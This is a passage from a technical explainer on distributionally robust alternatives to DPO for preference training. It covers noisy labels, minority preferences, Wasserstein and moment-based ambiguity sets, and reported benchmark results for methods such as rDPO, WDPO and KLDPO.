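Wu and colleagues nevertheless call their distribution "worst-case". In their example, a correctly labelled comparison has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a mislabelled one −1.0. With $\beta'=0.1$, the correct comparison counts about twice as much as in ordinary training and the mislabelled one hardly counts at all. Their theorem on an upper bound has the same sign problem. The proof limits how high the log-likelihood can be, and so how low the loss can be, which doesn't protect against a bad outcome. Dr. DPO makes good sense as robust statistics, but a developer who adopted it to prepare for a change of users would give less weight to the people the policy serves worst. The term "worst-case" has caused confusion elsewhere too. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes Xu and colleagues' work as an extension of Dr. DPO.

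The experiments reflect the different aims. Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a randomly chosen share of the comparisons. They measured how often the model's ranking of a test pair matched the annotator's. The table includes rDPO, another method designed for wrong labels.

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
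|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO is the most accurate at every flip rate, but most of its lead is present with no labels flipped. When the flip rate rises from 0% to 40%, accuracy falls by 8.4 points for DPO, 7.4 for Dr. DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. Wu and colleagues interpret Dr. DPO's lead at 0% as a sign that the original data contain errors. Real disagreement among annotators could also produce it, since the test judgments come from the same source as the training judgments, and a model that concentrates on the majority's tastes will predict most of them. A separate measure, in which GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, is harder to interpret because Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped.

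Xu and colleagues tested a change in preferences instead. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on judgments from an artificial scorer that mainly rewarded expressions of fear, then evaluated it with scorers that gave increasing weight to anger. DPO's performance fell sharply, while KLDPO's stayed stable. Neither experiment combines wrong labels with changed preferences, the case a developer is most likely to face.

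### Correcting for a known error rate

rDPO doesn't try to guess which labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each judgment has the same known probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being reversed at random. Let $\ell^{+}$ be the DPO loss for the judgment as recorded and $\ell^{-}$ the loss for the opposite judgment. The corrected loss is

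$$\hat\ell=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell^{+}-\varepsilon\,\ell^{-}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Let $a$ be the loss on the true judgment and $b$ the loss on its opposite. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the record is correct and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)a-\varepsilon b$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is reversed and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)b-\varepsilon a$. The average of the numerator is $(1-2\varepsilon)a$, because the terms in $b$ cancel. Dividing by the denominator, $1-2\varepsilon$, gives $a$, so the corrected loss equals the true loss on average.

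The correction adds the same constant, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to the gradient weight of every comparison. For the three comparisons above, an error rate of 20% changes their shares of the total weight from 13%, 33% and 53% to 21%, 33% and 45%. This reduces the relative influence of the badly fitted comparison, though much less than Dr. DPO does. A reversed label still pushes the policy the wrong way, and harder than under DPO, but the correct labels outweigh it. rDPO also needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO would need with clean labels, which is about 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

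Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on a task where they knew the correct labels. A sentiment classifier judged pairs of generated film reviews, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in positivity, then flipped 40% of the labels. Reviews from the rDPO model had an average positivity score of 0.99, the same as reviews from DPO trained on clean labels. DPO trained on the partly flipped set scored 0.88. Because a single classifier judged every pair, every unexpected label in this test was an error.

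### Errors and minority views can leave the same data

Human annotators rarely offer that certainty. In the earlier example, 70% of judgments favour the tactful answer and 30% the blunt one. If a share $p$ of annotators really prefer tact and each judgment is reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, the data satisfy

$$0.7=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

With no errors, 70% prefer tact. With an error rate of one in six, 80% do. With an error rate of 30%, everyone does, and the blunt choices are all mistakes. These explanations predict exactly the same data, so a larger sample of the same kind can't be used to tell them apart.

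If a developer sets $\varepsilon=0.3$ in rDPO, the corrected loss keeps falling as the score gap between the two answers grows, so nothing in the loss stops the policy from abandoning the blunt answer. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, which means testing different values on judgments held back from training. But held-back judgments from the same annotators have the same 70–30 split, and it is just as unclear whether the 30% are mistakes or real preferences.

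Mistaking a real preference for a labelling error can do more harm when a method estimates an error rate for each comparison. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives no weight to a comparison whose estimated probability of being reversed is 0.5. Above that level, it trains the policy towards the opposite judgment, unless the policy is already confident in the recorded one. This is the right response to a misclick, but if the annotator really preferred the answer they chose, the policy learns to give people like them the answer they rejected.

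### What would tell them apart

More judgments of the same pair help, but it matters who gives them. Kim and colleagues point out that a single label is only one draw from the underlying preference probability, and that averaging several annotators' votes estimates that probability. Such votes would show the 70–30 split in a particular pair, but not whether the 30% were mistaken.

Asking the same people twice is more informative. Suppose each of 100 annotators judges the pair two times and doesn't remember the first answer. If everyone prefers tact but errs 30% of the time, each person has a $2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$ chance of giving two different answers, so about 42 people will contradict themselves. If 30 people prefer bluntness and everyone answers reliably, there will be no contradictions. Eighteen contradictions would suggest an error rate of 10%, since $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$,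 and the equation above then gives $p=0.75$. A developer could run this check on a sample of comparisons and use the estimated error rate as the $\varepsilon$ that rDPO requires.

This approach cannot distinguish a change of mind from an error, and Kim and colleagues count inconsistency over time as noise. A shorter gap between the two judgments leaves less time for a real change but makes people more likely to remember their first answer. The approach also misses systematic mistakes, because someone who always prefers the longer of two answers, even when it contains a false claim, is perfectly consistent.

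If developers know which annotator gave each label, they can look for patterns across comparisons, even when each comparison has only one label. Suppose 30% of choices favor the blunt answer. If those choices are random errors, an annotator has about a six in a million chance of making ten in a row. If they reflect a stable taste, 30% of annotators will do so. Developers need to vary the order of the answers, because a careless annotator who always clicks the first one is also consistent. Asking annotators for their reasons can help with systematic mistakes. "I wanted a direct answer" describes a preference, while "this one got the sum right" is a claim someone can check. But reasons take time to collect, and people may make them up afterwards.

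### Removing outliers before taking the worst case

Some researchers try to protect against bad labels and neglected groups together. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) first asked why DRO often performed poorly on real data. They compared ordinary training with CVaR and chi-square DRO on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using 5,049 training records. Both DRO methods were less accurate and very unstable, on average and for the worst-served of four demographic groups. The researchers then removed the 200 records with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone, after which DRO was accurate and stable. This alone does not show that the removed records were bad, because they were chosen only for poor fit. More convincingly, when the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training suffered only slightly, but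 both DRO methods became much worse.

The proposed solution, DORO, combines an optimistic choice of which records to keep with a pessimistic assumption about how the kept population might change. In each training batch, it discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of records with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. For example, in a batch of 100 comparisons, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a CVaR set that protects the worst 20%, DORO drops the ten comparisons with the highest losses and trains on the next 18, which are 20% of the remaining 90.

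*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticises this approach's algorithm for having no guarantee of convergence and shows that its filtering can fail even at estimating an average from corrupted data. Nietert and colleagues have developed an outlier-robust method for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far records move instead of how much their weights change. Their method allows a fraction of the data to be corrupted and the rest to move by a limited amount.

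Better algorithms cannot solve the identification problem, because any group that supplies less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records may be removed completely. In the four-type example, discarding the worst-fitted 5% removes exactly the users of type C, which is what the developer wanted if those records were spam. The largest loss left in the data is then type B's 0.4, so no reweighting of the remaining records can produce a bound above 0.4, whatever the radius. If the type C users were real people, that bound is too low, because the loss in the example's deployment population is 0.44.

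## Sets that move probability between similar cases: Wasserstein distance

Reweighting and trimming work only with the records that annotators supplied. A set based on the *Wasserstein distance* also includes populations with new records that are close enough to the supplied ones. A developer who uses such a set must first decide how close any two prompts, answers or judgments are.

### The cheapest way to change one population into another

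Suppose we turn one population into another by changing some users from one type to another. Changing a user from type $i$ to type $j$ has a price $c(i,j)$, called the *ground cost*. A plan gives the fraction $m_{ij}$ of all users who change from $i$ to $j$, and the Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W(P_0,Q)=\min_{m\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,c(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j m_{ij}=p_i,\quad \sum_i m_{ij}=q_j.$$

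In the four-type example, a natural ground cost is the difference in how much directness two types want. The deployment population has shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Reaching those shares from the training population requires moving 30% of users from a directness of 0 to 1, 25% from 1 to 2, and 10% from 2 to 3. The Wasserstein distance is the sum of these moves, 0.65, whereas the KL divergence was infinite.

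### Extra loss against moving cost

The worst case is the set of changes that raises the loss most while keeping the total distance moved within the radius. The table lists how much each change raises the loss.

| Change | Extra loss | Cost | Extra loss per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A to C | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A to B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| A to D | 0.9 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B to D | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 |
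| C to D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

With a radius of 0.3, the adversary first moves all of type B to type C. This uses 0.25 of the radius and adds 0.125 to the expected loss. The adversary then uses the remaining 0.05 to move 2.5% of users from A to C, which adds another 0.02. The worst-case population is 67.5% type A and 32.5% type C, and the bound is $0.215+0.125+0.02=0.360$.

As with KL, we can replace the budget with a price. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derive this dual form for general distributions. For a finite number of cases it is

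$$B_{\mathcal U}=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\sum_i p_i\,\max_j\big[\ell_j-\lambda\,c(i,j)\big]\Big\}.$$

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the adversary moves each user to the type with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty. In the example, $\lambda = 0.4$ gives the lowest bound. Type A then contributes 0.1 per user, type B 0.5 (by moving to C) and type C 0.9, so the bound is $0.12+0.07+0.125+0.045=0.360$, as before. A type A user contributes 0.1 whether they stay or move to C, which is why only some of them move.

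The penalty per unit of distance moved is also the rate at which the bound grows with the radius. At a radius of 0.4, the bound reaches 0.4, the same as the bound for the compromise assistant, which gives every type a loss of 0.4. A developer who chose a larger radius would ship the compromise assistant.

If the loss never rises by more than $L$ per unit of ground cost, the bound is at most the nominal loss plus $L\rho$. Here $L=0.5$, so this limit is $0.215+0.15=0.365$, close to the exact answer. A Wasserstein set therefore penalises losses that rise steeply between similar cases, as when a policy serves one group well and a similar group badly, whereas f-divergences penalise the spread of the losses regardless of how similar the cases are.

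### The position of an unseen type

The set now includes populations with type D users. Moving 10% of users from A to D produces a population at a Wasserstein distance of exactly 0.3, with a loss of 0.305. The worst case at this radius doesn't include type D, because D is too far away relative to the extra loss it adds.

Swapping the positions of types B and D left every f-divergence bound unchanged, but it raises the Wasserstein bound from 0.360 to 0.485. Type D is now one step from type A, the largest group, and each unit of distance used to move users from A to D adds 0.9 to the expected loss. The adversary therefore moves 30% of all users from A to D. The shares and losses are the same as before, so the increase comes entirely from the position of type D, which the developer had to assign because that type is absent from the data.

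The developer also needs a loss for the unseen case. When the cases are preference records, the developer can compute DPO's loss even on an invented record, because it depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to the two answers, and a computer can calculate those for any text. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone would ask that question or make that judgment.

### The ground cost is the real choice

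Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the ambiguity set, "not only its radius", defines the shift a developer guards against. Dong also warns that a transport cost may not reflect what people consider similar. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* treats the ground cost as a way to include domain knowledge that f-divergences cannot incorporate, and lists a badly specified cost among the choices that can make a method fail.

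If the distance between any two different cases is 1, similarity no longer matters, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest fraction of users who must be moved, which is the total variation distance. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 20% of users from A to D, and the bound is 0.395, as found earlier for total variation.

The obvious ground cost for text is the distance between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar numbers. This handles rewording much better than KL does, since a prompt with one word changed usually stays close to the original. But "parents should be allowed to smack their children" and "parents should not be allowed to smack their children" share a topic and almost every word, so an embedding may put them closer together than two paraphrases of the same opinion. In that case, a set built on this cost would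 treat moving probability between opposite opinions as a smaller change than moving it between the paraphrases.

Setting a distance between judgments is harder than setting one between texts. Suppose two users see the same prompt and the same two answers but prefer different answers. The texts in their records are identical, so an embedding of those texts can't measure how far apart the records are. The developer must choose the distance $\kappa$ between records that differ only in which answer the user preferred.

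The distance $\kappa$ assigned to reversing a judgment directly affects training. Let $u$ be the policy's score gap in favour of the recorded answer. DPO's loss is $\log(1+e^{-u})$ for the judgment as recorded and $\log(1+e^{u})$ for the reversed one, so a reversal changes the loss by exactly $u$. Since every reversal adds the same distance, the adversary starts with the judgments the policy predicts most confidently. If $\kappa$ is zero, the adversary reverses every judgment the policy predicts correctly, so the safest policy has no preference between any two answers and learns nothing from the data. If $\kappa$ is too large for the set to allow any reversals, the set contains no population that judges a recorded pair differently, although it may contain reworded pairs with other judgments.

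Jian and Yang's TPO sets separate limits on changes in groups, prompts and judgments, so it doesn't have to measure all three on a single scale. Some researchers instead apply the Wasserstein distance to rewards, which are easier to compare than texts because they are numbers.

### A few large moves or many small ones

The definition above adds up costs in proportion to distance. A Wasserstein distance of order $p$ raises each distance to the power $p$, averages, and takes the $p$-th root:

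$$W_p(P_0,Q)=\Big(\min_m\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}\,c(i,j)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

As the order $p$ grows, the distance penalizes long moves more heavily. At order infinity, only the longest move counts, so no user may move further than the radius. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that at the same radius a higher-order set is strictly smaller and so less conservative.

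The order has a large effect on the bound in the example. With a radius of 0.3, the bound at order 1 is 0.360. At order 2, the average squared distance may not exceed 0.09, so the adversary can move only 9% of users from B to C, and the bound is 0.260. At order infinity, the adversary cannot move anyone because neighbouring types are one unit apart, so the bound is the nominal 0.215.

A higher-order set excludes distributions in which a small group differs greatly from everyone in the data. If 2% of users move a distance of 10 and the rest stay where they are, the distance between the distributions is 0.2 at order 1, about 1.4 at order 2 and 10 at order infinity. Li and Mao describe the same trade-off for financial returns, where a high-order set rules out distributions with frequent extreme losses. They propose distances between order 1 and order infinity, including one that averages only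 the top fraction of moves by distance. Order 1 suits an assistant's developer who worries about a small community with very different values, and a high order suits one who expects everyone's preferences to shift a little.

### WDPO and KLDPO

Alongside KLDPO, Xu and colleagues propose WDPO, which uses a Wasserstein set. Their theory allows any ground cost, but an exact search over every possible prompt and answer would take far too much computation, so the WDPO algorithm uses an approximation for small moves at order 2.

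Let $g_i$ be the fastest rate at which the loss on record $i$ rises as the record moves, and $s_i$ the distance it moves. The average loss rises by about the average of $g_is_i$, while the set requires the average of $s_i^2$ to stay below $\rho^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, used earlier for chi-square, gives the largest possible rise:

$$B_{\mathcal U}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i g_i^2},\qquad g_i=\lVert\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z_i)\rVert.$$

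WDPO thus adds a *gradient penalty* to the ordinary loss, which discourages policies whose loss changes quickly when a record changes slightly.

The theorem behind this formula assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of comparisons $n$ grows. Sampling error shrinks at the same rate, so the assumption is reasonable for a developer who worries only about a small sample. But if the assistant launches in a new country, collecting more data from the old users doesn't reduce the distance between them and the new ones.

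The implementation departs further from the set. Words are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them, and Xu and colleagues instead take the gradient with respect to the numbers in the model's embedding layer. This makes the ground cost a distance between word embeddings. The penalty therefore covers small changes to the prompt and answers but not a reversed judgment, which isn't a small change to any of those numbers.

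To reduce noise in large-scale training, they also replace the square root with the average squared gradient. They justify this by noting that $\sqrt x<x$ when $x>1$, so the new penalty is larger than the original only when the average squared gradient exceeds 1. Adding $\rho_o g_i^2$ to each loss corresponds to penalizing the adversary by a fixed $1/(4\rho_o)$ per unit of squared distance, because the most the adversary can gain when penalized by $\lambda$ per unit is $\max_s(g_is-\lambda s^2)=g_i^2/(4\lambda)$. The radius then varies with the gradients during training. KLDPO likewise fixes the temperature $\tau$ instead of the radius, and computes its weights within each batch of comparisons. So neither algorithm gives a worst-case bound for a set the developer chose in advance.

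### How much data the robust versions need

Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters learned by WDPO and KLDPO approach their ideal values at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. To halve the guaranteed error, a developer needs 4 times as much data with DPO and 16 times as much with the robust versions. The proof assumes a simple *log-linear* policy, in which fixed features of an answer determine its probability. It also assumes that every distribution in the set contains comparisons varied enough to determine all the parameters. The second assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the set grows.

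The slow rate comes from an indirect proof, which first shows that the worst-case loss on the sample is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its true value. Near the minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so an error of that size in the loss allows an error of about $n^{-1/4}$ in the parameters. For DPO, a more direct argument from the gradient is possible. The slow rate is an upper bound on the error, and the robust methods may learn faster than it suggests.

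Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, report a gap in this proof. The proof establishes the accuracy of the worst-case loss for one policy fixed in advance, then applies the result to the policy that training selects, which depends on the same data. A valid proof must cover all candidate policies at once. Sahu and Wells give such a proof for their own methods and add that the original rates do not show their dependence on the number of parameters.

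Even a complete proof would address only sampling error. It would show that, with more data from the same source, WDPO gets closer to the policy that performs best in the worst case around that source's distribution.

### Three experiments

In the experiment on fear and anger described earlier, the scorer was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained to recognise five emotions. A second copy of GPT-2 completed prompts made of the first four tokens of a text, and a mixture of the anger and fear scores determined which of two completions was preferred. The mixture was 10% anger and 90% fear in training, while the share of anger ranged from 0% to 100% in testing. WDPO, like KLDPO, stayed stable and beat DPO under this shift, whether the scores were averaged or multiplied.

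This is a real change in preferences, and the researchers controlled its size. But they measured the reward of the generated text rather than the loss on the new preferences, so the experiment does not test a worst-case bound. Weaker training could also make a policy look stable, because if the policy has moved less from its starting point, its text has lost less anger.

The next experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B on judgments from three pairs of equally weighted objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and tested each model on five objectives. For every pair, WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five, including objectives absent from training.

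Part of that success may come from less overfitting, which is unrelated to a change of users. One of the training pairs was correctness and helpfulness, and both were also test objectives. A method that guards against other preferences would normally do somewhat worse on the preferences it was trained for, but the robust versions did better on those too.

In the largest experiment, each model wrote ten answers to every prompt, and the researchers paired the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest to form a comparison. They tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers instruction following (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH), mathematics (MATH), graduate science (GPQA), multistep reasoning about stories (MUSR) and broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro). The table gives scores in percent, with one setting of each robust method per model.

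| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MUSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO (stopped early) | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.05$) | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B, WDPO ($\rho_o=0.01$) | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B, WDPO ($\rho_o=0.005$) | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
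| 8B, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

KLDPO makes large gains in instruction following at every model size, but it does worse than DPO on MUSR with all three models. With the 8B model, the MUSR score falls from 44% to 36%, or to 34% at $\tau=0.005$. Most of that drop comes from two of the three MUSR tasks, tracking where objects are and assigning people to teams. WDPO loses two points in mathematics with the 3B model. Xu and colleagues did not train an 8B version of WDPO, because its penalty requires a second gradient computation.

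The biggest gain, in mathematics with the 8B model, is largely due to a weak baseline. The 8B model trained with DPO scored 3%, less than the 1B model trained the same way, so DPO had probably damaged the larger model's mathematical ability or the format of its answers. More importantly, the leaderboard doesn't test how well a model handles a change in users. A mathematics problem has the same correct answer in every country, so a higher score doesn't show that a model serves people with different values better.

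### Several distances in one framework

Sahu and Wells compare Wasserstein, KL and chi-square sets within one training method. They start from REBEL, which works in rounds. In each round the current policy $\pi_t$ writes two answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training fits the change in the policy to the difference in scores by minimising

$$\ell=\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

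where $\eta$ controls the size of the update. Their DRO-REBEL replaces the average of this loss with its worst case over a set. The nominal distribution is new in each round and consists of the policy's own latest answers, so it avoids DPO's reliance on answers from an older model. The preferences at the centre of the set are still those of the reward model.

Sahu and Wells prove that the error for the Wasserstein and KL versions falls at the faster rate of $n^{-1/2}$, under further technical assumptions. They conjecture the same for chi-square. They are inconsistent about WDPO and KLDPO. In their introduction they extend the faster rate to both, but in their conclusion they only conjecture that it extends to DPO-based losses.

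They also repeated the emotion and ArmoRM experiments. On emotions, they found only modest gains for WDPO and KLDPO over DPO, and larger ones for the robust versions of REBEL. They then trained Llama models on ArmoRM's judgments and tested them on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, which comes closer to a real change of judges. The table shows how often training shifted the policy towards the answer that people had preferred, with margins of about 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points.

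| Method | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL, Wasserstein | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| REBEL, KL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| REBEL, chi-square | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Every robust version beats its ordinary counterpart, though WDPO's lead over DPO is within the margins. The chi-square version comes first, but it is unclear what it optimised. The correct dual for the chi-square set is

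$$\min_u\Big\{u+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\max(\ell_i-u,0)^2}\Big\},$$

and Sahu and Wells print $\sqrt{2\rho}$ where $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ belongs. At any radius below one half, their expression keeps falling as $u$ falls, so it cannot equal a worst-case loss. Their code may differ from the printed formula. In any case, the three robust versions of REBEL are within 1.2 points of each other, which gives a developer little reason to prefer one shape of set to another.

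## Sets defined by averages and other summary statistics

All the sets described so far start from individual records. A developer launching in a new country may have no such records, only a survey of people's average preferences there. A *moment set* can use this kind of information. It contains every population whose averages, variances or other summary statistics meet stated limits, and it needs no nominal distribution at its centre.

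### The worst population with a given average

In the four-type example, the training population wants a directness of 0.35 on average. Suppose a developer knows this average and the assistant's loss on each type, but not how many users belong to each type. The worst case follows from drawing a straight line that is never below the loss. If $d$ is the directness a type wants, the line $0.1+0.4d$ equals the loss for types A and C and lies above it for B and D. The average loss therefore cannot exceed the average height of the line, which depends only on average directness:

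$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i\;\le\;\sum_i q_i\,(0.1+0.4\,d_i)=0.1+0.4\times0.35=0.24.$$

A population of only types A and C reaches this limit. It must be 82.5% type A and 17.5% type C to have the right average.

If average directness may rise by up to 0.3, the bound is 0.36, and the worst case is 67.5% type A and 32.5% type C. The Wasserstein set of radius 0.3 had the same worst case. Moving users a total distance of 0.3 cannot change the average by more than 0.3, so the moment set contains the Wasserstein set, and here the additional populations do not raise the bound. When the allowed rise and the radius are both zero, the Wasserstein bound is the nominal loss of 0.215, but the moment bound is still 0.24.

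Suppose a survey in the new country finds an average directness of 1.0, as in the example's deployment population. The first assistant's bound is then 0.5, so the developer ships the compromise assistant, whose loss is 0.4 for everyone. This is the right decision, because the first assistant's loss would have been 0.44, and it required no judgments from the new users. The developer also didn't need to know type D's loss, as long as it was no higher than 1.3, the height of the line at type D's directness. But the survey had to measure the characteristic that the loss depends on. An average for something unrelated, such as age, would have left the bound at 1.0.

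Averages are also easier to estimate than whole distributions. *Discrete Approximation Scheme in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and Zhang, 2021) gives this as the usual motivation for moment sets. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) cites a stronger argument from finance, that only means and covariances can reasonably be estimated from price histories, but warns that these are uncertain too. A survey average also has sampling error and may be out of date, so a developer should allow a range around it.

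### From Scarf's newsvendor to Delage and Ye

Scarf's newsvendor of 1958 knows only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand. Each copy costs $c$ and sells for $p$, and unsold copies are worthless. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate Scarf's solution. Unless the profit margin is very small, the order with the best worst-case profit is

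$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}},\qquad \eta=1-\frac cp.$$

When demand has a mean of 100 copies and a standard deviation of 30, and each copy costs one fifth of its price, the newsvendor orders 122.5 copies. Under the worst distribution for that order, demand is 85 copies with probability 80% and 160 with probability 20%.

Real demand hardly ever looks like this. Critics quoted by Das and colleagues therefore worry that the method guards against unrealistic scenarios and does badly in more likely ones. Das and colleagues reply that the method should be judged by the order it recommends, not the distribution behind it. If demand were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, the best order would be 125 copies, almost the same as Scarf's. They also show that Scarf's order is optimal for a mostly continuous distribution with infinite variance,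 in which extremely high demand is much more common than under a normal distribution. This heavy tail makes a large difference when running out is costly compared with overstocking. If a copy cost only 1% of its price, Scarf's formula would give an order of 248 copies, against 170 for normal demand. An unrealistic worst case can therefore lead to a sensible order, but protecting against rare shortages can mean buying many more copies.

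Moment sets typically have worst-case distributions with few points. If a developer fixes $m$ averages and a worst case exists, some worst-case distribution needs at most $m+1$ distinct cases. This concentration on a few cases also occurs with many distance-based sets. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, give it as one reason DRO produces conservative decisions. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) obtains more varied worst cases by changing the objective instead of the set. It replaces expected profit with a measure that gives more weight to outcomes the newsvendor considers severe.

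Scarf treated the mean and variance as known. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, allow for errors in both. Let $Z$ be a list of numbers describing a user, such as the directness and formality they want, and let $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance matrix in the sample. The set contains every distribution $Q$ that satisfies

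$$(\mathbb E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad \mathbb E_Q\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

$\gamma_1$ limits how far the mean can move, measured relative to the spread in the sample. $\gamma_2$ limits the spread around the sample mean. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the limit on spread applies in every direction, so it covers combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately.

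In the example, the variance of directness in the training population is 0.3275, so $\gamma_1=0.275$ allows the average to rise by 0.3. Setting $\gamma_2=2$ limits the spread enough to rule out the population with no moderate users. The bound is then 0.329 instead of 0.36, and the worst-case shares are 52% type A, 31% type B and 17% type C.

*Untying the Knot between a Stochastic Program and its Distribution* (Delage, 2011) reports a test on investment portfolios drawn from 30 stocks. Over 300 experiments, the robust portfolio outperformed one optimised for the observed returns 79% of the time. Stock returns, like users, change between data collection and the decision, but the test gives no direct evidence about preferences.

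### How many users are badly served

A developer may care more about how many users have a very high loss than about the average loss. Here the summary statistics describe the loss itself, which has a mean of 0.215 and a variance of 0.0413 in the training population. If the developer knows only the mean and that losses cannot be negative, they can use Markov's inequality to conclude only that at most $0.215/0.9\approx24\%$ of users have a loss of 0.9 or more.

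The variance gives a better limit. Let $t=0.9-0.215=0.685$ be the distance from the mean to the threshold. For any $a\ge0$, a user with a loss of at least 0.9 has $(\ell-\bar\ell+a)^2\ge(t+a)^2$, so

$$P(\ell\ge0.9)\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E\big[(\ell-\bar\ell+a)^2\big]}{(t+a)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+a^2}{(t+a)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is lowest at $a=\sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. This bound is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, and it gives an upper limit of 8.1%, compared with 5% in the data.

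One distribution reaches the limit, with 8.1% of users having a loss of 0.9 and the other 91.9% all having a loss of about 0.155. Even if a population splits into a small dissatisfied group and a large satisfied one, it seems unlikely that everyone in the large group would be equally satisfied. In the example, this distribution is impossible because no type has a loss of 0.155. If losses can take only the four values in the table, at most 5% of users in a population with this mean and variance can have a loss of 0.9 or more. Much of the caution in a moment bound can therefore come from cases that the developer could have ruled out by stating which losses are possible.

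### What more data cannot settle

Delage gives limits that tighten as the sample grows. With $n$ independent observations of a bounded quantity, $\gamma_1$ can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and $\gamma_2$ can approach 1 at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. But even perfect knowledge of the mean and covariance doesn't determine the distribution. The example's deployment population (40%, 30%, 20% and 10%) and a population split equally between types A and C both have a mean directness of 1 and a variance of 1. The first assistant's loss is 0.44 in the deployment population and 0.5 in the other, but a developer who knew only the mean and variance couldn't tell which population it was.

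The size of the gap depends on the problem. With only the mean, the bound for the training population stays at 0.24 no matter how many users the developer surveys. Adding the variance lowers the bound to the true loss of 0.215, but only because the example has so few types.

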